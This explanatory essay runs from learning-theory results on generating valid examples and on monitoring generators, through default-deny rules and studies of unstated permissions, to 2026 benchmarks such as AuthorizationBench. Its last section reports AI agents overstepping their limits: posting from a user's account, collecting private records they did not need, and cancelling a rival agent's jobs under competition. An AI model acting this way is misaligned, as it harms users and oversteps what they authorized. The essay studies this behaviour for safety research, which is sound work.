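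## Generating valid examples without identifying the language, from 2024

Gold's learner has to identify the right language, but a language model only has to write valid sentences in it. Similarly, an email assistant only has to pick emails that its user would let it archive. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's setup but required the learner only to generate new valid sentences. They proved that a learner can then succeed with any countable collection of infinite languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered first, second and so on, even if the list never ends. This covers the infinite regular and context-free languages, although no learner can identify every language in either class from positive examples alone.

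The teacher presents the target's strings as before, but after each example the learner outputs a string instead of naming a language. The learner *generates in the limit* if, from some step on, every string it outputs belongs to the target and has not yet appeared among the examples. The languages must be infinite, or the learner would run out of new strings.

A simplified version of one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples shows how much easier generation can be than identification. Suppose that for each *n* there is a candidate containing all the integers from −*n* upward, and that one more candidate contains every integer. This is a growing chain together with its union, so no learner can identify the target. But a learner that adds 1 to the largest example so far always generates a valid example, whichever candidate is the target, and doesn't need to know whether a number like −50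 is allowed.

This learner stays within the closure, the strings that every remaining candidate accepts. For other classes, the closure may contain nothing new. Suppose each candidate consists of an endless sequence with equal steps, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, plus any finite set of extra integers. All the examples so far might be extras, so no new number is certain to be valid. A learner can still succeed by adding the gap between the two largest examples to the largest one. If they are 20 and 23, it outputs 26. Unlike the first learner, it has to risk mistakes, but there are only finitely many extras, so eventually the two largest examples both come from the sequence and its outputs are valid.

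### Critical languages

Generating from the first candidate on the list that fits the examples fails for the same reason as in Gold's game. If a candidate listed before the target contains the whole target and more, no example will rule it out, and the learner can produce invalid strings forever.

Smaller candidates are safer, but an infinite list may have no smallest candidate that fits. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare each candidate only with those before it. A candidate is *critical* if it fits all the examples so far and every earlier candidate that fits them contains it. After *t* examples, the learner finds the last critical candidate among the first *t* and outputs its first new string.

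Here is a run on a list of five candidates:

1. all positive integers
2. multiples of 3
3. even numbers (the target)
4. multiples of 4
5. even numbers from 8 upward

| Step | New example | Candidates that fit | Critical candidates | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 (invalid) |
| 2 | 24 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3 (invalid) |
| 3 | 36 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 3 (invalid) |
| 4 | 8 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 4 |
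| 5 | 10 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 14 |
| 6 | 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 4 |

At step 3, the even numbers fit but aren't critical, because the multiples of 3 also fit and don't contain all the even numbers. The number 8 then rules out the multiples of 3. From that point on, every output is valid, although at steps 4 and 5 the learner generates from the wrong language.

The proof that this always works is short. Only finitely many candidates come before the target. If one of them lacks some string of the target, the teacher eventually presents that string, which rules the candidate out. The earlier candidates that remain all contain the whole target, so the target becomes critical and stays critical. Every critical candidate further down the list is then a subset of the target. The latest critical candidate is therefore the target or a subset of it. Its strings are valid either way, so the learner doesn't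 need to know which it is.

If the list is finite, the examples eventually rule out every candidate smaller than the target, and the learner settles on the target. The learner may never settle if the list is infinite, because it may keep reaching new candidates that are smaller than the target and still fit the examples seen so far.

A program can't always determine whether one infinite language contains another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program therefore compares only the first *m* strings in a fixed ordering of all possible strings, and raises *m* until it finds a string to output. In their example, every one of the first 13 strings that is in the fifth language is also in the third. The 14th is in the fifth language but not the third, so the program goes back to the third language and outputs the 15th string. Each correction moves the program to an earlier candidate, so it can make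 only finitely many before it finds an output. Li and Zhang (2026) verified both versions of the method in *GenLimitLib*, a library of computer-checked results about generation in the limit.

### Ever narrower output

The method can produce only a tiny part of the target. Suppose candidate *k* consists of the first *k* even numbers and all the multiples of 2ᵏ. Candidate 1 is then the set of all even numbers, and we can take it as the target. If the teacher presents 2, 4, 6 and so on in order, candidate *t* is always critical after *t* examples, so the learner generates from it. It outputs 1,024 after 10 examples and 1,048,576 after 20. Every output is correct because it is even, but the learner outputs only powers of 2.

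Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the method's early mistakes to *hallucination*, in which a language model produces plausible falsehoods. They compare its later narrowness to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. They left open whether a generator could avoid both.

Kalavasis and colleagues answered this for a strict definition of breadth, under which the generator must be able to produce every valid string it has not yet seen. If no learner can identify the languages in a class, no generator for that class can eventually achieve both full breadth and validity. The proof assumes that a program can determine which strings the generator can produce, which holds for any model that writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

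To see why, suppose such a generator existed. Apart from the examples it had already seen, it could produce exactly the strings in the target. A learner could then use the generator to check whether any other string is valid, which would give it the negative examples it needs to identify the target. Allowing the generator to miss finitely many valid strings doesn't help if the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing. But if the generator also learns from negative examples, it can achieve both breadth and validity for every countable list.

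A less strict measure counts everything the generator has output over the whole run. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei showed earlier that a generator can always become valid and still cover half of the target in the long run, if we rank the target's strings and look at longer and longer stretches from the top. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) gives simpler methods for covering a large share of the target. So a better method can avoid the basic method's collapse to powers of 2. A generator that outputs one string per example can't guarantee more than half, because the teacher can present about half of the strings before the generator outputs them. A generator that outputs nine strings per example can cover 90%.

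Covering half of the target overall can still leave large gaps. For example, an assistant might archive most of the newsletters it is allowed to archive but hardly any of the receipts. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, require good coverage in every sufficiently long stretch of the target, wherever it starts. For some lists, no valid generator can guarantee more than zero coverage by this measure. For every share between zero and one half, they also construct a list and a target for which that share is the best possible.

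If the strings lie on a single line, one generator can do as well as possible for every target at once. This isn't always true when each string has two or more coordinates, such as when a language model represents a text as a list of numbers. The best generator for one target may have to do worse on another, so the designer must decide which targets matter more.

### Checking whether a generator ever goes wrong

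A person who supervises a generator needs to know whether it can produce anything outside the target. Suppose the target is either all the integers or the integers from −*n* upward for some *n*, and a generator can output any integer. The generator is faultless if the target is all the integers and faulty otherwise. Generating valid integers for this class takes one line of arithmetic, but a monitor that sees only positive examples can't reliably check this generator, because any finite set of examples also fits some candidate that starts lower than all of them.

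This is a case of the result by Karbasi and colleagues that such a monitor can exist only for identifiable classes. Their proof turns any successful monitor into a learner that identifies the target. After *t* examples, this learner does the following:

1. It takes the first *t* candidates and drops those that lack any of the examples.
2. It treats each remaining candidate as the output of a generator and asks the monitor whether that generator ever leaves the target.
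3. It guesses the first candidate that the monitor clears.

Only finitely many candidates come before the target. Some lack a string in the target, and the examples eventually rule them out. The others contain the whole target plus extra strings. Positive examples can't rule these out, but the monitor eventually reports that they are too broad. The target passes both tests, so the learner settles on it.

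The proof in the other direction is simpler. Given a learner that identifies the target, a monitor can check more and more strings against the learner's current guess. It reports a fault if the generator can produce a string that the guess excludes.

With labeled negative examples, a simple method works for every countable list. The monitor reports a fault if the generator can produce any string that has appeared with the label "invalid", and otherwise reports no fault. If the generator is faulty, one of its invalid strings eventually appears with that label. However, somebody must eventually label every possible string, and until then, "no fault" only means that the monitor has not found one.

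The theorem is about everything a generator could ever produce. Judging a single action is easy in the limit, because a monitor can classify the action as forbidden until it appears among the examples, and every permitted action eventually appears. But such a monitor would block every permitted action that nobody has demonstrated yet.

### Several guesses, and pairs with one wrong member

Suppose there are infinitely many senders, and a user lets her assistant archive mail from all of them or from all but one. No learner can identify her rule by making one guess at a time. According to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, two guesses at a time are enough here. One guess is always "any sender". The other is "any sender except X", where X is the first person in a fixed list of senders whose mail has not yet appeared among the examples. If she forbids one sender,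 everyone before that person in the list eventually appears, and the second guess becomes correct and stays correct.

If she might forbid two senders, the learner needs three guesses. In general, *k* guesses are enough exactly when the class splits into *k* smaller classes, each of which a learner can identify with one guess. For some classes, no fixed number of guesses is enough.

An assistant can use such a list without knowing which guess is right. Once the list always includes the correct rule, any email that every guess allows is safe to archive. In the two-guess example, the guesses differ only on X, so the assistant can archive everyone else's mail and ask about X. As the sets *S*ₙ and **N** showed, this doesn't help with every class.

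*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* studies a weak kind of negative evidence. Each observation is a pair of items, exactly one of which is valid, and the learner isn't told which. For example, a user might say that one of the last two actions was wrong without saying which.

Such pairs can be less useful than positive examples. If the permitted emails are either all newsletters or all receipts, one positive example identifies the rule. Pairs of one newsletter and one receipt always fit both rules, so the learner can neither identify the rule nor safely archive anything. When the data contain no errors, pairs make both identification and generation possible for fewer classes than positive examples do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee of generation for every countable list does not hold for pairs.

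Pairs can also be more useful. Suppose the user forbids exactly one sender, and the assistant learns that exactly one of Ann and Bob is allowed. The forbidden sender must be Ann or Bob, so everyone else is allowed. If the next pair is Ann and Carol, the forbidden sender is Ann. Every correct pair must include her, so as more pairs arrive, the learner can eventually identify her despite any finite number of mistaken pairs. By contrast, a single mistake among positive examples can make this class impossible to identify.

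### Agents and monitors

If we treat the set of permitted actions as a language, these results suggest that staying inside the set is easier than recognizing every departure from it. An agent that is unsure what it is permitted to do can follow a narrower rule that excludes everything forbidden, even if it also excludes some actions its user would allow. A monitor can't limit itself to the clear cases, because it has to judge whatever the agent does.

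A monitor could still use Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method by approving only actions in the latest critical candidate. It would eventually stop approving forbidden actions, but it might block more and more permitted ones as the candidates narrowed. Without negative examples, a monitor can therefore be safe in the limit for any countable list of infinite permitted sets, but for many lists it can't also be accurate.

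Agents can't always choose their actions freely. If a user asks her assistant to deal with a particular email, it can't archive a safer one instead. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts, where the learner has to complete the beginning of a string, but only for prompts that have arbitrarily long valid completions in every candidate language. But a user's request might have no permitted completion, and then the agent would have to recognize that it should stop.

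Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, find that generation can become impossible when the learner must also avoid harmful strings. Their learner sees labeled examples from a target language and from a harmful language that may overlap with it. It must output new strings that belong to the target and aren't harmful, or signal that it can't if at most finitely many such strings exist. For some classes of languages, no learner can do this, even if it can ask whether one candidate language contains another. The teacher can keep choosing examples that make it look as though safe strings remain, so the learner has to keep producing them. But in the end every string in the target is harmful, and the learner should have stopped.

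The harmful examples are negative examples, but they don't cover everything outside the target, so they are less informative than Gold's informant. A string can also appear as part of the target long before it appears as harmful, so the learner can't treat it as safe in the meantime.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also argue that a learner able to solve every such problem could identify every class of languages. Their construction doesn't establish this, because it uses the safe generator only to find out which candidate languages contain which others, and Gold's proof applies even to learners that already know that. Their proof that the general task is impossible doesn't depend on this construction.

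They also show that the task is possible if every candidate target has infinitely many strings outside every candidate harmful language. The learner can then combine a small candidate for the target with a large candidate for the harmful language. For the harmful language, it can take the first candidate on the list that fits. This method failed for ordinary generation because the learner could get stuck on a candidate that was too broad. Here, getting stuck that way only makes the learner more cautious.

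### Before the last mistake

Like Gold's definition, the basic theorem puts no limit on how many mistakes the learner makes or when it makes the last one. An agent can't wait until its mistakes are over to start acting, because it never knows whether it has made its last one.

Li and Zhang describe three guarantees of increasing strength. In the basic version, the time of the last mistake may depend on both the target and the order of the examples. A method by Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju gives a stronger guarantee, in which the number of distinct examples needed depends on the target but not on the order of the examples. In the strongest version, the same number of distinct examples is enough for every target in the class.

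Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every finite list of infinite languages, some fixed number of distinct examples is enough for a learner to generate valid new ones. If every group of candidates with only finitely many strings in common shares at most seven, then eight distinct examples are enough. The candidates that still fit share at least those eight strings, so they must share infinitely many, and the learner can safely generate from those. If we imagine an endless supply of emails, an assistant with the three nested rules about newsletters needs no examples, because all three rules allow it to archive old newsletters. But no fixed number of examples guarantees that a learner can identify which of the three rules is right.

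For infinite lists, the number of examples needed can be far too large to be practical. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* that this is true even for the regular languages and some simpler classes.

A learner that makes fewer mistakes may make its last one later. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) left this trade-off as an open question, and Li and Zhang settled it for one family of classes. Suppose candidate *k* consists of blocks 1 to *k*, with 100 strings in each, plus infinitely many strings that belong to no other candidate. When the examples so far are exactly blocks 1 to *k*, the learner can guess candidate *k* and output one of the strings unique to it, or guess a later candidate and output a string from block *k* + 1.

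If the target is candidate 10, a learner that always bets on a later candidate makes at most one mistake, but that mistake may come after 1,000 distinct examples. A learner that always bets on the current candidate can make nine mistakes, the last after 900 examples. A designer who mainly wants to limit the number of forbidden actions would choose the first learner, while one who wants reliable behavior sooner would choose the second.

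The proof of the basic theorem also requires error-free examples. If the teacher presents even one string that isn't in the target, the target no longer fits the examples, and the learner permanently rules it out.

The examples must also be complete. Suppose the candidates are, in order, "newsletters and letters" and "newsletters and receipts", and the user's actual rule is the second. Only an archived receipt can refute the first candidate. If she is happy to see receipts archived but never archives one herself, the first candidate remains the only critical one, and the assistant may start archiving her letters.

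## Whether the unmentioned is forbidden or allowed, from 1975

An assistant that has only seen its user archive old newsletters still has to handle a new receipt somehow, even if only by leaving it alone. Rules for people also leave cases unmentioned. A parent who says "You can't play in the living room" hasn't said whether the child can play in the kitchen.

A *closure principle* is a rule that determines whether each action not covered by the explicit rules is allowed or forbidden. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, describe two. Under *natural liberty*, people may do anything that no rule forbids, so a child who has heard only "You can play in the living room" may also play in the kitchen. Under *residual prohibition*, people may do only what some rule permits, so the same child must stay in the living room. In computer security, the corresponding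 policies are default-allow and default-deny.

Let *U* be the set of all possible actions, *P* the listed permissions and *F* the listed prohibitions. Natural liberty permits everything in *U* except *F*, while residual prohibition permits only *P*. For a learner that sees only positive examples, *F* is empty, so natural liberty permits everything. If *P* contains only the examples, residual prohibition permits nothing new. Neither principle is much use until something has turned the examples into rules about kinds of action.

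### Fail-safe defaults

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, is to list who has access instead of who doesn't. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

Their main argument is that people notice access denied by mistake more readily than access granted by mistake. Suppose an administrator keeps a list of people who may read the salary file and forgets an accountant. The accountant can't open the file and complains the same morning. If the administrator instead lists the people who may *not* read it and forgets a contractor, the contractor can read everyone's salary, and nothing in normal use reveals the mistake. In a large system, somebody will always overlook a few files or people, so denying access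 by default is safer.

This is the asymmetry from Gold's game again, with the accountant's complaint as the positive example that exposes a rule that is too narrow.

This argument covers only forgotten entries, but a permission list can also contain entries that are too generous. If the administrator tires of complaints and opens the whole salary folder to the finance department, the mistake is as hard to notice as a missing prohibition. Complaints about refusals only lengthen the list, so overly generous entries pile up unless someone reviews them. A refusal is safe only in that nobody gains access, and it can still do damage if the user urgently needs the action.

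For social morality, Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, prefer the opposite default. They argue that natural liberty suits open, changing societies because it lets people explore new circumstances. It also lets people exploit whatever the rule-writers didn't think of, as in a famous cricket case that Gaus and Nichols mention. In 1981 New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie a match with Australia. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made it impossible to hit a six. Officials held that the rules permitted this, but the furor eventually involved the Australian prime minister.

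The better default depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an unmentioned action is forbidden, and count refusing a permitted action as a harm of 1. If doing something forbidden is 100 times as bad, acting has an expected harm of 5 (0.05 × 100) and refusing has an expected harm of 0.95 (0.95 × 1), so the agent should refuse. If it is only twice as bad, the expected harm of acting is 0.1, so the agent should act.

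### The third barn

In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), Nichols and Gaus reported experiments on which principle people adopt. Stegall and colleagues later repeated the basic test with 40 adults in each group. Participants read about a farm with four barns, where the mice have a rule book with only two rules, both about the red and yellow barns. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible and how forbidden it was for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn. The table gives the average ratings.

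| The two rules | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit the red and yellow barns | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| Mice must not visit the red and yellow barns | 5.74 | 1.52 |
| Mice must visit the red and yellow barns | 4.02 | 2.68 |

Neither of the first two rule books mentions the green barn, yet people treated it as nearly off limits after reading permissions and as almost entirely open after reading prohibitions. The last group's rating of 4.02 wasn't reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, so it only weakly supports Stegall and colleagues' conclusion that adults who have met their obligations feel free to do other things. Individual ratings in that group were spread almost as widely as the scale allows, so people seem to have disagreed about what "must" implies.

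Earlier results were less consistent. In the first two studies that Gaus and Nichols reported, with 114 and 49 people, those who had learned prohibitions reliably inferred natural liberty, but the answers of those who had learned permissions didn't differ reliably from chance. In a later study of 93 people, the two groups differed strongly. Another group in that study, who learned one permission and one prohibition, gave answers much closer to those of the prohibition group. *Unspoken Rules* likewise found that people tended towards liberty when the rules were mixed. The tendency to infer liberty was weaker when the unmentioned action might cause harm, as the calculation about costs suggests.

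Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged four to six, using "okay", "not okay" and "have to". After two permissions, 23 of 34 children said the green barn was not okay, which narrowly missed statistical significance. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. After two obligations, 23 of 33 said it was not okay, although adults had tended to say it was okay.

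*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (*Cognitive Science*, June 2026) reports results from 115 adults and 120 children of the same ages. Children who learned prohibitions were restrictive about the unmentioned case until age five. Stegall and colleagues had planned to test 120 children, so this appears to be the finished version of the same project and probably isn't an independent confirmation.

The restrictive answers fit other evidence that young children are strict about norms. But a four-year-old who hears that two barns are not okay may just conclude that barns are not okay, generalizing from two examples of what is forbidden without using a closure principle.

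### What a helpful teacher leaves out

Nichols and Gaus had predicted the adults' answers from *pedagogical sampling*, the assumption that a teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative things to say. Suppose a farm has ten barns and mice may visit all but two. A helpful teacher will name the two forbidden barns, because naming the eight permitted ones takes longer. If mice may visit only two, she will name those two. So a learner who hears two permissions can infer that the other barns are forbidden, and one who hears two prohibitions can infer that the others are permitted. Some participants reasoned this way. One wrote that if the green barn were off limits, there would be a rule saying so.

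How much the learner can infer depends on how the teacher chose her statements. Suppose each of the farm's four barns is equally likely to be open or closed, and the learner hears that mice may visit the red and yellow ones.

| How the teacher chose what to say | Chance that the green barn is forbidden |
|---|---|
| She picked two barns at random and gave the rule for each | 50% |
| She picked two permitted barns at random | 73% |
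| She wrote out the full list of permissions or of prohibitions, whichever was shorter | 100% |

The first two teachers correspond to weak and strong sampling, respectively. The 73% comes from how likely the second teacher was to name the red and yellow barns under each possible set of permitted barns. If only those two are permitted, she had to name them. If one more barn is permitted, she had a one-in-three chance of naming these two, and if all four are permitted, she had a one-in-six chance. The green barn is forbidden in the first case and in one of the two cases with three permitted barns, so the probability that it is forbidden is (1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6), or 8/11.

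The third teacher's list settles the matter because it is complete. The participants had a similar assurance, since the story said the book contained only two rules. An email assistant has no such assurance about its user's first 20 emails.

Pedagogical sampling doesn't fully explain what people did. A book with one permission and one prohibition is symmetrical, so it gives no reason to lean either way about a third barn. People still leaned towards thinking it was allowed, perhaps because most of the rules they know are prohibitions.

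### When nobody is teaching

A rule such as "mice may visit the red barn" covers every visit to that barn, whereas a demonstration is a single action, and the learner has to work out what kind of action it stands for. Similarity therefore has different implications in the two cases. If a teacher lists the permitted barns and leaves out a green barn much like the red one, the omission suggests that it is forbidden, because the teacher would surely have listed it if it were allowed. But when a user archives 20 old newsletters, a 21st is more likely to be permitted because it resembles them, and it would be absurd for the assistant to refuse to archive it because it wasn't among the 20.

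An assistant therefore has to generalize first and apply a closure principle afterwards, and the principle doesn't determine whether the generalization should stop at "old newsletters" or at "newsletters".

The demonstrator may also have chosen her examples without meaning to teach. In *Showing Versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues found in two experiments that people systematically change what they do when trying to teach. Even standard learning programs, which weren't built to expect a teacher, learned better from these demonstrations. A user who wants to show her assistant the range of what it may archive might pick one newsletter, one receipt and one delivery notice. If she is only clearing her inbox, she may archive whatever is at the top.

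*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) examines which assumption is safer for a robot learning a person's objective. A "literal" robot assumes that she is simply pursuing the objective, while a "pedagogic" robot assumes that she is teaching it. The paper proves that a pedagogic robot paired with a person who isn't teaching always does worse than a literal robot paired with a person who is. A robot that can't tell whether the person is teaching should therefore lean towards the literal assumption. This gives the email assistant a reason not to assume that its user left receipts out on purpose.

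Default-deny is a decision about how to act, so an assistant could still leave receipts alone without believing that the user objects to having them archived. If she later asks the assistant to archive one, it can go ahead if it was only unsure, but if it had become confident that this was forbidden, it might treat her request as a mistake.

Children often read rules into behavior that nobody meant as a lesson. According to *The direct perception hypothesis*, a child who sees someone deliberately perform an unnecessary action will take it to be how the thing is done. An assistant that did the same might see its user open newsletters before archiving them and conclude that it must always open them too.

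Telling the assistant the rule would often work better than showing it examples. In a cooperative teaching game, *Show or Tell?* found that language was more likely than demonstrations to convey nuanced information, but suffered more when the teacher and learner didn't perceive the same things. "Archive the newsletters" is a more precise instruction than 20 archived emails if the user and the assistant agree on what a newsletter is.

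### Permissions built from logs

Security engineers have long built lists of normal behavior from records of programs in ordinary use. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. Their method slides a short window along the record and stores in a database which calls follow which, and at what distance. It then counts the combinations in a new record that aren't in the database. In their small example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces four mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

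They tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They wrote 112 test messages that covered as many normal variations as possible, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database needed only about 1,500 entries. They estimated that it covered about one in two million of the possible patterns, so abnormal behavior could produce many patterns that were not in it.

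Every attack they tried produced some mismatches, but so did an innocent error. When two accounts forward their mail to each other, messages loop between them, which can slow the machines down. With the six-call window, the loop produced 1.8% mismatches, whereas an attack that tricked sendmail into overwriting files produced only 0.3%. Any cut-off low enough to catch that attack would also flag the loop.

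Forrest and colleagues reported the numbers but did not act on them. Somayaji and Forrest's *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* describes pH, a system that watches every running program and delays or aborts unusual calls. This turned a description of normal behavior into something close to a default-deny policy.

Such a policy blocks legitimate actions that happen to be missing from the log. A job that runs once a year has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a 90-day log. An engineer can estimate how often the policy will block legitimate actions, without any negative examples, using a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next action will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of logged actions. If 50 kinds occur once among 10,000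 actions, the policy will block about one legitimate action in 200. This estimate assumes that the program keeps behaving as it did during the recording. It also counts all actions equally, although some rare ones, such as a yearly backup test, may matter more than others.

The opposite problem is that whatever happens during the recording becomes permitted. Whenever normal mail produced a mismatch, Forrest and colleagues added it to the database. This was safe because they had written the messages themselves. They also suggested that a site could build its database entirely from its own everyday use. In that case, a break-in during the recording would count as normal from then on.

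Linux administrators face a similar risk with audit2allow, a tool for the security system SELinux. It reads a log of requests that SELinux refused and writes rules that would allow them. If a program tried to read a password file it didn't need, the new rules will allow it to, unless the administrator spots the line and removes it.

A log can also have too little detail to distinguish allowed actions from forbidden ones. Forrest and colleagues recorded that a program opened a file but not which file, so opening a harmless file and opening a secret one looked the same. They also expected to miss an intruder using somebody else's account, since the programs would behave normally.

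An AI agent that learned its permissions from an office's records would have the same difficulties. If the staff email each other passwords every day, the agent will learn that this is allowed. Cleaning up the records by dropping every action that occurs only once would remove an isolated mistake, but it would also remove the yearly backup test and leave the password emails in.

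## What AI agents do where permission was never stated, 2025 and 2026

An agent asked to find room on a user's calendar for a meeting might delete her other events. Sharma and Grossman (2026) give this example in *AC4A* and point out that agents usually get access to a whole application or to none of it. The agent can delete her dentist's appointment, but she hasn't told it to and wouldn't approve. She hasn't told it to move her lunch by half an hour either, but she might well approve of that. So what an agent can do, what its user has told or shown it that it may do, and what she would approve if it asked can all differ. Software normally enforces limits only on what the agent can do.

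Tighter access rights would narrow this gap but not close it. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, observes that organizations reassign work by the hour but change access rights slowly, so people and agents can nearly always do more than their current job requires. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has caused an incident, even though her access rights allowed it.

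Users may also approve of more than they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people supervised an agent during a simulated trip. Of the 34 who checked every action, 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight, even though the call wasn't part of the task. A study that scores agents only against their instructions will therefore count some actions that users would have approved as violations.

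### AuthorizationBench

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that would exceed what the user authorized. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent exceeds its authorization if it posts on the forum from the user's account.

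The tasks run on simulated services, which don't block the unauthorized action. The agent can always finish the task without taking that action. A language model plays the user, replies only when the agent contacts it, and refuses any proposal that goes beyond the request.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools). The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. It was about the same, 19.1%, among runs in which the agent completed the task.

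More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with violations in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. If a request doesn't state its limits, an agent can't find them by thinking harder about the request, although it might realize that it should ask.

Agents committed violations more often under ordinary circumstances than under attack. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the violation rate was 23.5% under pressures such as vague wording or an urgent item next to the relevant one, and 17.6% when a third party had planted malicious instructions. In another 91 pairs, the rate was similar whether the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). A benchmark that counted only harmful outcomes would have missed over a third of the violations.

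Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the rest. But in 214 of the 313 runs with both a violation and a question, the first question came after the first violation, too late to prevent it. The violation rate is 4.9% (99 of 2,034) if we count only the runs in which the agent asked before any violation. This rate overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps with its first action has no chance to ask beforehand. Agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways, and real users are less consistent than the simulated user, which always refused.

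Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. The benchmark doesn't support this for everyday work, because they built the tasks from known failures and gave each one a source of pressure. For the benchmark's own tasks, the 19.2% rate may be too low, since the judges looked only for violations listed in advance. The limits can also be unclear to the judges. An agent asked to send some performance dates to a booking agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer considered this a violation, but the language model that judged the runs didn't.

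### Temptation and the list of options

Other studies report very different rates, largely because they use different kinds of tasks. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorized actions in 19.5% of harmless coding tasks. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which used deliberately incomplete instructions, agents crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that each offer a laborious permitted route and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. In one task, an agent has all the contact details it needs to draft a follow-up email, but it could write a richer one by looking through private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Across 25,207 runs with 13 models, the most capable models took unauthorized steps in 43% to 61% of their runs, most often by collecting data they didn't need. Llama 4 Maverick took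 unauthorized steps in only 3% of its runs, but it completed just 27% of its tasks, so it may have done too little to overstep.

The shortcuts were rarely necessary, since at least one run succeeded without them on 86% of the tasks. But a task passed Cao and colleagues' automatic check only if an agent took an unauthorized step in at least two of eight trial runs (four by each of two models). They describe the result as a stress test. One of the two trial models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest violation rate, 60.5%. The selection probably inflated that figure, because it favored tasks on which this model had already taken unauthorized steps.

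Kanchi studied what prompts an agent to use access it was never meant to use. Two agents each prepared a software release on shared machines, and each could cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed, whether the instructions listed interfering with the other agent as an option, and whether the instructions stated what interfering would achieve. The table gives the number of episodes, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

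| Situation | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option not listed (each of four versions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listed, no competition, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Listed, competition, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Listed, competition, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same access throughout, so the differences come from how the instructions presented the options and the goal. An email assistant might likewise delete more messages if its menu puts "delete" next to "archive" than if it has to look for the command.

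Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes. But they mostly objected to the harm, and seldom mentioned that the other agent's work was outside their assignment. Objecting only to harm would not have protected Emily, whose agent deleted only promotions.

### Stating the limits

Agents respect limits much better when they are written down. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, removed the statement of what was authorized from otherwise identical prompts, and the share of runs in which Claude Code did more than it should rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. They take this as a sign that agents match the wording of such a statement instead of working out the limits from the task.

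*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reports the reverse experiment. The researchers added a sentence to each of 128 requests to limit what the agent could do, for example by allowing it to delete only the user's own files for one project. Three coding agents then attempted all the tasks again, and none proposed an action outside those limits in 384 runs. With the original requests, the agents had made unauthorized changes in 13 to 54 of the 128 tasks, depending on the agent.

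This is encouraging, but the researchers derived the added sentences from the answer key. A user would have to anticipate which limits matter, and she often leaves them out because they haven't occurred to her.

### Instructions, not demonstrations

These studies all test how agents interpret instructions, not what they infer from demonstrations, such as watching a user archive 20 newsletters. No published study appears to have given agents a record of permitted actions without a statement of scope and then measured how far beyond those actions the agents went.

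Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could show an agent the 20 old newsletters, then leave it alone with recent newsletters, receipts, personal letters and a delete button. They could tell some agents that the user had picked the examples at random from everything she wanted archived, and others that she had been clearing out one folder. An agent that understood how the examples were chosen should generalize less in the first condition. We can't infer from the AuthorizationBench results whether agents would do so, because a request at least names the task, whereas an agent given only a demonstration has to infer it.

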